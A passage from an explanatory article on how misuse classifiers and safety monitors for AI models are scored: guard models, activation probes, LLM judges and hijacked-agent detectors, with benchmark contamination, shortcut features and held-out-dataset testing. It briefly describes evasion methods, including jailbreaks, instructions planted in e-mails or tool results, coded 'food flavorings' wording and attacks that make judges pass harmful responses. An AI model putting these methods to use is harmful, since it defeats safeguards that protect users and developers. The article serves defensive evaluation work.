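# How well classifiers that screen AI outputs for misuse hold up under harder tests

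## What do misuse classifiers read, and how are they scored?

A misuse classifier is an automatic system that labels an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions as harmful or acceptable. Companies that offer large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents) run these classifiers alongside the model because training it to refuse dangerous requests does not stop every jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the refusals. When a classifier flags something, the surrounding system may block the answer, send the session to a human analyst or hand the request to a different model. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic passes flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, according to the launch post quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Classifiers can also flag plainly harmless requests. Soon after the launch, the question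 "What is protein?" triggered the switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

Developers use test scores to summarise how often a classifier flags harmless text and how often it misses real misuse. These scores are often close to perfect when the test data resemble the training data. To interpret a score, a reader has to know what text the classifier read, which examples it trained on and what alarm threshold it used.

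### Four kinds of classifier

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to sort prompts or responses into harmful and unharmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that Alibaba's Qwen Team built from its own Qwen3 models. The guard receives a written safety policy and a conversation, then writes a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe on the user's latest message or the assistant's latest reply. The team trained it on over 1.19 million examples, 59% of them responses and 41% prompts. Other Qwen models voted on missing labels, so the guard was trained partly on their judgments.

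When a guard gives its verdict in words, researchers can use the probability it assigns to the unsafe verdict as a score. *AERIC* (2026), a study of harmful dialogue, had Google's guard ShieldGemma judge each exchange under four policies and used the highest of the four probabilities as the exchange's score. WildGuard, another guard tested there, gave only a yes or a no, so researchers could not adjust the threshold for raising an alarm.

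An activation probe reads numbers instead of text. As a language model processes each token (a word or piece of a word), its layers compute long lists of numbers, the activations, and a probe is a small classifier that developers train on them while the language model itself stays fixed. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind developed to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes cover prompts only. The simplest one computes

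$$f(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j \qquad\text{and raises an alarm if}\qquad \sigma\big(f(S)+b\big)>\tau .$$

Here $x_j$ is the list of activations at token $j$ of a prompt $S$ with $n$ tokens. The weights $w$ and offset $b$ are learned from labelled prompts, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The threshold $\tau$ is the level at which the probe raises an alarm. The probe adds almost no computation because the language model already computes the activations.

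A classifier's score depends on the proportion of harmful examples in its training data, so an output of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of misuse in real traffic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained prompt probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, but assumed that harmful prompts make up a negligible share of real traffic. Under those conditions, the score is useful for ranking prompts by how suspicious they are, but much less useful as a probability.

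LLM judges are language models instructed or fine-tuned to decide whether a response is harmful. They overlap with guard models that read responses, which do the same job. An instructed judge needs no training for the task. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 received each response with the harmful request behind it and judged whether the response refused and whether it gave operationally useful harmful content. On the harmful-content question, its labels matched those of a second judge, GPT-4o, for 95.2% of 250 responses, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.67. Against a human annotator, on another 185 responses, kappa was 0.86.

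Judges are worse at recognising less blatant harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that they recognise violent content better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges changed definitions of safety and found that the judges mostly kept applying their original standards. These weaknesses can also affect how other classifiers are scored, because researchers often treat a judge's verdicts as the correct answers when testing another classifier.

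Trace detectors are used on agents, which are LLM systems that act by calling tools such as mail clients or payment services. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in a web page or e-mail that it reads. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) represents a session as a sequence of steps, each with a tool name, the arguments the agent passed and the observation the tool returned. Some detectors in the study read only tool names, argument counts and the lengths of observations, while others read the full text, including planted instructions. AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that prompts an LLM, reads the user's request and the agent's actions but never the observations. The team trained its own detectors on synthetic sessions and counted failed attacks as negatives, so a high score means that the session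 looks hijacked, and a session with only a failed attack should score low.

### Prompt, response or both

Guards, probes and judges can all read a prompt, a response, or both, and results for one kind of text do not apply to another. For example, if someone asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, one model might decline and another might list the steps, but a classifier that reads only the prompt has to give both conversations the same label.

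Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how often a prompt's label matches the label of the response. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models and used an LLM judge to label the resulting 41,944 prompt-response pairs. About half the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful, and the two labels agreed on 50.46% of pairs. At least one model gave a harmful answer to 509 of the prompts, and all seven gave harmful answers to only 18. Some of the mismatch arises because two of the four prompt sources label attempts to override a model's instructions rather than requests for something harmful. Still, most of the disagreements in a hand-checked sample were malicious-labelled prompts that received safe answers.

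The study then fine-tuned five classifiers on the pairs and tested them with and without the response. Its main measure, AUPRC, averages precision (the share of alarms that are right) over all alarm levels; random guessing would score about 0.036. Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, scored 0.052 from the prompt alone and 0.885 with the response. The other four gained less, scoring 0.38 to 0.51 from prompts alone and 0.65 to 0.71 with responses. None of the five was trained on prompts alone, which might have raised their prompt-only scores.

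A classifier that reads only the response can miss harmful answers written in code. Anthropic reports in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that attackers have persuaded models to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which looks innocent without the request. The company therefore moved to an "exchange classifier", which reads the output in the context of the input. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) count 2 serious breaches in 226,000 attack attempts against the exchange classifier, and 13 in 695,000 against the earlier pair of separate input and output classifiers. The two systems guarded different Claude models, though the team doubts that this affected the comparison much.

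Whether responses are harder to classify than prompts depends on the data. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), the report on a guard for outputs, finds responses harder on all three of its benchmarks that label both prompts and responses. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives mixed results for the classifier WildGuard. WildGuard's F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms, is 88.9 for prompts and 75.4 for responses on the WildGuard test set, but 80.7 for prompts and 83.2 for responses on Aegis 2.0.

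### One deployed system

Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-stage system that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe on Sonnet's activations monitors every exchange as the model writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the second classifier's. In a month-long trial on live traffic from December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries, so roughly one escalation in 110 would have ended in a refusal. The probe's threshold can be low because a false alarm at that stage only uses some extra computing.

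The paper defines the 0.05% figure as the share of all queries that the system refused, whereas Anthropic's announcement calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries". The two rates are about the same if nearly all traffic is harmless. But the figure didn't require labeling the traffic, and it doesn't measure how much misuse went unflagged.

The definition of misuse can also change. Anthropic trains these classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. To narrow the biology classifier on Fable 5, the company rewrote the rules, generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*). For the next version, Anthropic claims in *Made with Fable 5.1* that false positives in cybersecurity fell by 60%, and attributes part of the drop to a policy change that lets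 users search for software vulnerabilities. That part of the drop came from relabelling requests rather than from better detection.

### Training, validation and test data

Developers divide their labelled examples into training, validation and test data. They use the training data to set the classifier's internal weights, and the validation data to choose between versions and set the threshold. The score they publish comes from the test data, which they keep out of both earlier steps.

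The simplest way to divide the data is a random split, which assigns examples to training or test by chance. This makes the test too easy when some examples are related. Mishra and colleagues had seven responses to every prompt, so a random split of the prompt-response pairs could have put five responses to a prompt in training and the other two in the test. They instead kept all the responses to a prompt on the same side. A split like this, which keeps related examples together so that the test differs from the training data in a chosen respect, is a harder split.

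How much harder the test becomes depends on which examples the split keeps together. In that study, the training and test examples come from the same four prompt sources, so the test is still in-distribution. An out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ from the training examples in source, topic, length or style. To build one, researchers may hold out a whole subject area or an entire dataset. The leave-one-dataset-out procedure holds out each dataset in turn.

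Kramár and colleagues trained the DeepMind probes on short prompts and set thresholds without any long ones, then tested the probes on attacks in prompts they had padded with whole code repositories. The simple averaging probe missed 13.69% of the short attacks and 99.13% of the long ones, a failure that a test on short prompts alone would not have revealed. It missed so many long attacks because, in the formula above, a few harmful tokens barely change the average when most of the prompt is ordinary code.

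### A worked example with 1,000 responses

Take 1,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier that flags 125 of them. Suppose 80 of the flagged responses are harmful and 45 are harmless. A confusion matrix sets out the four possible outcomes:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful responses that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 combines precision and recall as $2PR/(P+R)$, which gives 0.71 here and falls towards zero if either does. Accuracy is the share of all responses that the classifier labels correctly, 935 of 1,000 (80 harmful and 855 harmless),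 or 93.5%.

A classifier can have high accuracy and still catch no misuse. In a pool of 900 harmless responses and 100 harmful ones, a classifier that never flags anything is right 90% of the time. The averaging probe came close to this on long prompts, where it missed nearly every attack and flagged 0.5% of the harmless prompts. Those rates would give it an accuracy of 89.6% in a pool where one prompt in ten is an attack.

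The operating threshold is the score above which the classifier raises an alarm in use. Moving it changes every figure except the underlying scores. Here is the same imaginary classifier at three thresholds, with the one that flags nothing for comparison:

| Threshold | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Recall | FPR | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 9 | 50% | 1% | 85% | 0.63 | 94.1% |
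| Middle | 80 | 45 | 80% | 5% | 64% | 0.71 | 93.5% |
| Low | 95 | 180 | 95% | 20% | 35% | 0.51 | 81.5% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | undefined | 0 | 90.0% |

Accuracy is highest at the threshold that misses half of the harmful items, and the threshold that catches 95% of them is less accurate than flagging nothing. Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of screened items that are harmful, and drops if prevalence is lower than the one in ten assumed here.

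Real guards show the same tradeoff between precision and recall. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 of them on 79,331 prompts, without responses. OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard had a precision of 81% and a recall of 25%. Qwen's guard had the highest recall, 84%, but the paper counted its "controversial" verdicts as unsafe. Counting those same verdicts as safe would have lowered its recall to 47%, moving it from first place to tenth, and raised its precision from 69% to 89%, without any change in the guard's answers.

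AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against FPR as the threshold moves, and the area equals the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. A single confusion matrix gives only one point on the curve. Connecting the points for the three thresholds in the table with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.94, which means the classifier correctly ranks about 84,600 of the 90,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless response.

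But most of the area under the ROC curve lies at false-positive rates (FPRs) no company would accept. Anthropic set the thresholds in its comparisons so that a classifier refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. Cunningham and colleagues' study of prompt probes therefore used a version of AUROC that covers only FPRs between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives the low end more weight. The imaginary test is too small to measure an FPR of 0.1%, which would be less than one false alarm in its 900 harmless responses.

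Choosing the operating threshold requires a judgement about how serious each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error on validation data, with weights of 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a legitimate security question. They then kept the threshold fixed for the test. Tuning it on the test data would use information that isn't available when the classifier is in use.

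### Similar data, different data and adaptive attackers

A single accuracy figure does not separate three questions: whether the classifier works on new examples of the kind it trained on, whether it works on examples from another source or in another form, and whether it keeps working when somebody studies its mistakes and adapts.

A random split tests a classifier only on data similar to its training data. Harder splits and fresh datasets test it on data that differ in whatever respect the tester chose. None of these tests includes a person who adapts to the classifier. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) treats shifts in the data separately from attacks on the judge itself, and reports attacks that made some judges pass every harmful response as safe. The improved DeepMind probes handled long prompts far better than the averaging probe but did not significantly reduce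 the success of adaptive attacks. Abbasi and colleagues assume an attacker who does not adapt. They audited eleven published evaluations of trace detectors and found that one tested adaptive attackers. Measuring resistance to adaptive attacks requires people who try to break the system, such as the red-teamers who spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's.

The tests discussed here measure how classifiers perform on data that resembles their training data and on data that differs from it. Good results on both would not show how well a classifier holds up against an attacker, but a bad result on the different data is a warning, because an attacker can supply such data on purpose.

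## How can a test score overstate what a classifier has learned?

Developers use a test score to predict how well a classifier will do on new text. The prediction is too optimistic if the classifier can label the test examples correctly without recognising harm. Splitting a dataset randomly into training and test sets allows this in three ways: the test set may contain copies of training examples, it may contain close variants of them, or an example's source may reveal its label.

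### Copies and near-copies

A large classifier can memorise a text together with its label. When the same text turns up in the test, perhaps with a word or a comma changed, a correct answer may show only that the classifier remembers it. If a share $c$ of the test consists of such copies, the accuracy is

$$A_{\text{test}}=(1-c)\,A_{\text{new}}+c\,A_{\text{copied}},$$

where $A_{\text{new}}$ is the accuracy on unfamiliar text and $A_{\text{copied}}$ the accuracy on the copies. A classifier that labels 70% of unfamiliar texts correctly and remembers every copy would score 79% on a test in which three examples in ten are copies. The inflation is $c\,(A_{\text{copied}}-A_{\text{new}})$, so it is small if copies are rare or if the classifier does about as well without them.

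Copies of training examples get into tests because researchers build safety datasets from earlier ones. Mishra and colleagues took their plainly harmful prompts from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions. Fomin (2026) also included AdvBench among the 18 datasets gathered in *When Benchmarks Lie* to test classifiers that read prompts. A developer who trains on one such compilation and tests on another can easily miss that some prompts appear in both.

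### Relatives

A training example and a test example can be related without sharing a sentence. They may use the same template for different requests, be turns from the same conversation, or have been written by the same model. A classifier that learns the template or the model's writing style in training can then use it to classify the test example.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much training on a benchmark's problems can raise scores, though they studied language models solving reasoning and coding problems rather than misuse classifiers. They split a benchmark in half, fine-tuned the open model Olmo 3 on copies or rewritten versions of the problems in one half, and tested it on the original problems from both. On the reasoning benchmark MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves.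 On the coding benchmark MBPP, fine-tuning on rewritten problems raised accuracy by 2 points on the half used for training and by 7 points on the other.

Training on texts that only resembled MuSR problems barely changed the MuSR score. Scores on similar benchmarks mostly stayed flat too, which suggests the model had learned something about the benchmark but little about reasoning. However, the comparison benchmark for MuSR is a weak check because Olmo 3 scores close to chance on it.

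### Labels that coincide with the source

Suppose a developer has 1,000 responses. Source A supplies 500 harmful ones, all written as numbered lists, and Source B supplies 500 harmless ones, all written in plain paragraphs. The developer randomly picks 800 for training and keeps the other 200 for the test, say 100 from each source.

The rule "flag numbered lists" labels every training example correctly. A rule that recognised harm could do no better, so nothing in the training data favours it over the formatting rule, which is probably easier to learn. The formatting rule also gets all 200 test examples right. Now the developer obtains 200 responses from a source C, which are formatted like B's but half of which are harmful:

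| Test data | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Accuracy | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of A and B | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Source C, in paragraphs | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Source C, rewritten as lists | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% | 100% | 0.5 |

The rule scores 50% on source C, and all of its correct answers are on harmless responses. Numbered lists are a shortcut here, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but does not make a response harmful or harmless. The developer could not have found this problem using only A and B, because every random split of them gives 100% and holding out A leaves only harmless examples to train on. Finding it requires a third source or some harmful responses in B's format.

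Real training sets can look much like this. *SafeThinker* (2026) describes a classifier trained on 6,000 harmless examples from two general-purpose instruction and conversation datasets and 4,950 harmful queries from a third dataset, so each example's source determines its label. The classifier could therefore have learned to tell the datasets apart instead of recognizing harm, but the composition of the training set doesn't show that it did.

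After Fomin merged two of the 18 datasets, six of the resulting 17 contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's source dataset from a language model's internal features was right 96.6% of the time. Probes trained to detect malicious prompts reached an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which rotates random splits, but 0.912 when Fomin held out whole datasets. Fomin traces the concern to earlier research that found models often succeeded for the wrong reasons in image recognition and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

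Developers can make an example's source less predictive of its label. Mishra and colleagues trained on a judge's label for each response, so a prompt from AdvBench could end up in a prompt-response pair labelled safe. The team behind HiveTraceGuard-Pro, a guard model for Russian and English, paired harmful examples with harmless ones on the same subject where it could. It also wrapped some examples in role-play templates, and used 78 of the 84 templates with both harmful and harmless examples, so those 78 alone don't determine the label.

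### The Baszta audit

Baszta is a small classifier from the company Billennium that screens Polish text for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Its training data and tests consist mostly of social-media posts and prompts, so the results below are weak evidence about classifiers that screen AI responses. Before reporting scores on public benchmarks in *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) searched their training and validation data for every benchmark text, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

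| Benchmark | Texts | Found in the data | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL-Guard | 900 | 899 | Excluded it |
| PL-Guard, adversarial version | 900 | 765 | Excluded it |
| KLEJ CBD | 1,000 | 149 | Dropped the matches |
| BAN-PL | 24,000 | 461 | Dropped the matches |
| HateCheck-PL | 3,815 | 0 | Kept it |
| PolyGuardPrompts-PL | 1,725 | 0 | Kept it |
| Gadzi Język | 520 | 0 | Kept it as the main comparison |

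The PL-Guard overlap arose because the team had added both versions of the benchmark to its training pool as ordinary sources, not because web scraping had picked them up by accident. PL-Guard is carefully annotated and contains real harmless examples, which made it attractive for training as well as testing.

On PL-Guard, Baszta detects unsafe text with an F1 of 0.997 and flags 1.0% of the safe texts. On the four other public benchmarks, its F1 is between 0.56 and 0.67. Memorisation probably explains part of the difference, but the tasks also differ. For instance, BAN-PL labels profane posts as harmless if moderators left them up, and Baszta flags 85.5% of the posts labelled harmless.

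The main comparison set, Gadzi Język, passed the audit, but its score still overstates what Baszta has learned. About 97% of its prompts carry the crime label. On the part the team kept for testing, Baszta reached an F1 of 0.929, pooled over all five categories, while a rule that labels every prompt "crime" reached 0.910. The team had also used Gadzi Język to choose between versions of the model, which tends to raise the chosen version's score even when none of the prompts were in the training data.

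### The HiveTraceGuard-Pro audit

Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, looked for partial as well as exact matches between benchmark texts and the 736,803 texts in their training corpus. They measured the share of each benchmark text's short word sequences that also occurred in the corpus, with a score of 1 meaning that all of them did. To check the method, they planted test examples in the corpus. The search found the intact copies in full, and copies with a fifth of the text cut off still scored at least 0.70.

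They then removed matching examples from the tests and scored the same trained model again. The table covers tests on prompts:

| Benchmark | Overlap with training data | Removed from the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian prompt injection | at least 27.1% | Matches, under several rules | Recall of 0.999 changes by less than 0.001 |
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 21.3% | 199 exact matches | F1 goes from 0.8229 to 0.8230 |
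| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 21.3% | Everything with at least half its text in the corpus | F1 falls to 0.809 |
| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% | The whole affected category | Recall falls from 0.806 to 0.784 |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% | Matches | F1 changes by 0.017 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.42% | Matches | F1 changes by less than 0.005 |

The overlap between S-Eval and the training corpus comes from shared templates. It is all in one category of attacks, whose publicly available wrapping text appears word for word in the corpus. The guard catches 99.6% of that category and 78.4% of everything else. The category makes up only a tenth of the benchmark, so removing it lowers the overall score by about two points. Some of the 21-point difference may be because those attacks are easy to spot, so the audit does not show that training explains all of it.

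The guard scored 0.999 on the Russian injection set (prompts that try to override a model's instructions), but it had seen part of the set in training because the team used the set's original repository as a training source. Removing the test prompts that matched training data could hardly change the score, since the guard missed only 4 of the 4,417 attacks to begin with. Oblakov and colleagues therefore do not treat the score as an independent estimate of how the guard would do on new attacks.

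### Why a stable score proves little

The Aegis result does not establish that a 21% overlap did no harm. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), a study of classifiers for brain-tumour scans, warns that people routinely misread a stable score as evidence of a sound benchmark. Its protocol is to score each model on the official test, on the same test without duplicates and on a separate outside dataset.

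Removing test items that match the training data doesn't change the trained classifier. The comparison shows whether the classifier does better on those items than on the rest of the benchmark, but training on the matches may have raised its score on the rest too. In Spiesberger and colleagues' MuSR experiment, scores rose by about 20 points on both the half of the test that the model had practised and the half it hadn't. Removing the practised half would have left the score almost unchanged and still inflated by about 20 points. Nobody has shown that guard models behave this way, but because they might, a developer who wants to know how much the overlap contributed has to retrain the guard without it.

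### What matching misses

Checking for exact matches misses any copy that has been reworded. Górski and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own audit. KLEJ CBD comes from a larger Polish corpus that also supplies 38% of one of the sets they checked it against, so slightly different versions of the same posts could remain among the 851 texts they kept.

Looser matching finds more overlap with test data, but developers have to decide how much similarity to allow. An early version of the HiveTraceGuard-Pro filter, which compared runs of four characters, removed 92–96% of candidate training examples. A later rule removed too many of the harmless examples that the team had matched by topic to harmful ones. For most of the corpus, the team then removed only exact matches of 40 characters or more and flagged other matches for review. Although Aegis 2.0 was on the filter's list of tests to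 protect, the 21.3% overlap remained.

Word matching also fails across languages. The English injection benchmark contains the same 4,417 attacks as the Russian one, in translation, yet its measured overlap is 0.07%, compared with at least 27.1% for the Russian version. The scan also misses matches when someone has transliterated the text or typed it in the wrong keyboard layout, and the training corpus contains tens of thousands of examples altered in these ways.

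In Spiesberger and colleagues' study of coding problems, no standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the training items that posed a test problem in different words. All the filters together removed 10.87% of such items for one benchmark and 0.57% for another. These figures may not carry over to harmful requests, because two programming tasks can look very different and need the same solution. They do show that training data can pass these filters and still contain test problems in different words. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), on a guard for text and images, reports no complete duplicates between its training data and 17 evaluation sets. That rules out verbatim copies of whole examples, but not paraphrases or shared templates.

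Outsiders usually cannot run these checks because companies do not publish their guards' training data. When Górski and colleagues compared Baszta with guards from other developers, they could only presume that the benchmarks were new to those guards. In the HiveTraceGuard-Pro comparison of 15 guards, an NVIDIA guard whose training data derive partly from Aegis 2.0 scored highest on Aegis 2.0 prompts.

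### Public prompts against new ones

Testers who can't see a classifier's training data can still write new test examples. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study, with no model responses included. Every guard was less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, at 6.5 percentage points. Young suggests that the guards may have been trained on the public benchmarks, but says the gap cannot prove it.

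One problem is that the two sets have different proportions of harmful prompts. By the paper's totals, the public set has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and the new set has 135 harmful and 10 harmless. (The paper's counts for individual sources add up to 100 more than its total, so these numbers may be slightly off.) Because the new set has so few harmless prompts, a guard that rarely flags anything will be less accurate on it even if it detects harmful prompts just as well.

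The paper's overall results are enough to calculate recall on harmful prompts alone. The figures for new prompts are ranges because the paper does not give each guard's results on the ten harmless ones.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
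| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B loses 26 points of accuracy but little or no recall, catching roughly one harmful prompt in five in both sets. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also shows no clear loss of recall, but it catches only about half of the harmful prompts. Young argues that guards should be judged mainly by how well they generalise, not by overall accuracy. The size of the gap between the two sets would be a poor measure of generalisation, since a guard that classified prompts at random would have no gap.

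The change in composition explains almost none of the drop in Qwen3Guard-8B's recall. Its recall still falls by more than 50 points, far more than the 8.2-point margin of error Young gives for the new set. That margin treats the prompts as independent, but more than half of them belong to two categories, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even so, chance seems unlikely to have produced a drop of that size.

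The new prompts may be harder. Young wrote them in styles that seemed likely to get past the guards, and acknowledges the bias this introduces. Difficulty also varies widely among the public prompts. Averaged over the ten guards, the error rate ranges from 8.9% to 27.8% across the categories of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and is about 55% on two other public collections. Qwen3Guard's score could have dropped because of contamination, or because the guard had learned to recognise blatant requests without ever seeing the test. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher would need new prompts of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones, or access to the training data.

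A score can still be inflated when the test set is private. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination in AI benchmarks into five types and argue that keeping the test private prevents only the first, in which the test items themselves reach the training data. It doesn't help when a new item follows a template the model saw in training. They propose changing details that should not matter, such as names and numbers, and reporting how much the score changes.

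There is less evidence of this kind for responses. Oblakov and colleagues set aside 156 Russian dialogues before development and scored the finished guard on them once. Given only the replies, the guard flagged 40 of the 71 safe ones, a false-positive rate of 56.3%, compared with 4.3% and 19.3% on two sets that the team had consulted during development. It missed 22.4% of the harmful replies, not much more than the 18.0% and 19.3% it missed on the earlier sets. Repeated use of those sets may have inflated the guard's scores on them, but the new replies are also unusual, because all of them continue role-play from attempted jailbreaks. As with Young's prompts, the examples were both new and of a different type, so the results can't separate the two effects.

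## How much accuracy is lost when whole datasets are held out?

A classifier that recognises the source of each example can do well on a random split. Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) removes that advantage. With datasets $D_1,\dots,D_K$, the tester

1. sets one dataset, $D_i$, aside,
2. trains a new classifier on all the others,
3. scores that classifier on $D_i$,
4. puts $D_i$ back and repeats the steps with the next dataset, until each one has served as the test.

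In symbols, the score for dataset $i$ is

$$\text{LODO}_i = M\big(f_{\mathcal D\setminus D_i},\,D_i\big),$$

where $f_{\mathcal D\setminus D_i}$ is the classifier trained without $D_i$ and $M$ is a measure such as accuracy or AUROC. This gives $K$ separate scores. The tester can also pool the predictions from all $K$ rounds and compute one overall figure. Datasets that contain only harmful or only harmless examples have no AUROC of their own, so they can only contribute to a pooled one.

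Researchers who study how models handle new kinds of data already used this procedure, and Fomin applied it to classifiers of malicious prompts. Each round takes minutes for a simple probe, but $K$ rounds could take too much compute for a guard model that needs fine-tuning every time.

### Results on prompts

Fomin's 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and e-mails or tool results with planted instructions. The harmless ones include office e-mails and ordinary questions to chatbots. None of the probes read a model's response. Merging two of the datasets left 17 rounds of testing.

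| Model whose activations the probe reads | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmful-harmless pairs that the probe ranks incorrectly rises from 0.4% under cross-validation to 8.8% under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing. Cross-validation also obscures differences between models. Qwen-3.5-2B scores slightly higher than Llama-3.1-8B under cross-validation but 8 points lower under LODO. A probe on Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUC of 0.910 under LODO, no better than the 8B model, though Fomin did not run cross-validation on it.

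The true gaps may be slightly larger than those in the table. Fomin chose which layer and token position to read for each model by comparing LODO accuracy, so the held-out datasets had some influence on the probes they were used to test.

Six of the datasets come with official test sets, which allows a comparison dataset by dataset. These figures are for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | Prompts in official test | Accuracy on them | Prompts in LODO test | Accuracy on them | Gap in points |
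|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 10,000 | 94.5% | 10,000 | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 27,728 | 99.5% | 10,114 | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 5,000 | 95.8% | 5,000 | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 4,000 | 99.2% | 10,000 | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 116 | 80.2% | 546 | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 2,060 | 97.9% | 8,236 | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The first accuracy column uses each dataset's official test set, and the second uses the pool that Fomin assembled, with most datasets capped at 10,000 prompts. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so some of each gap could come from that. The AUROC comparison should avoid this problem, since cross-validation and LODO both run on the capped pool. The 2.5-point gap on Deepset is about three prompts out of 116, which could easily be chance. The four large gaps are each measured on thousands of prompts, so chance can't explain them.

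A dataset's topic is a poor predictor of how well the probe will do on it. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the Llama-3.1-8B probe catches 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when each is held out. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks planted in tool results, the Llama probe catches 98.9%, while the Qwen-3.5-2B probe catches none.

Part of the loss in accuracy comes from the threshold. Fomin used 0.5 throughout, but the best threshold for a held-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Using 0.01 everywhere would have raised the pooled F1 from 0.793 to 0.848. The pooled AUROC has a related problem. It compares scores from 17 separately trained probes, so it falls if some probes give higher scores overall than others. A developer could correct for this with labelled examples from the new source, but the test assumes there are none. On some datasets, no threshold would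 help much. On BIPIA, which hides instructions in e-mails, code and tables, the AUROC within the dataset is only 0.655.

At the 0.5 threshold, the Llama-3.1-8B probe also falsely flagged 6.8% of prompts from the held-out harmless datasets. In *Looking Inside*, its account of the study, Zenity Labs, where Fomin works, considers that rate too high for a standalone defence and recommends the probe as one part of a larger system.

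### Does the choice of datasets create the gap?

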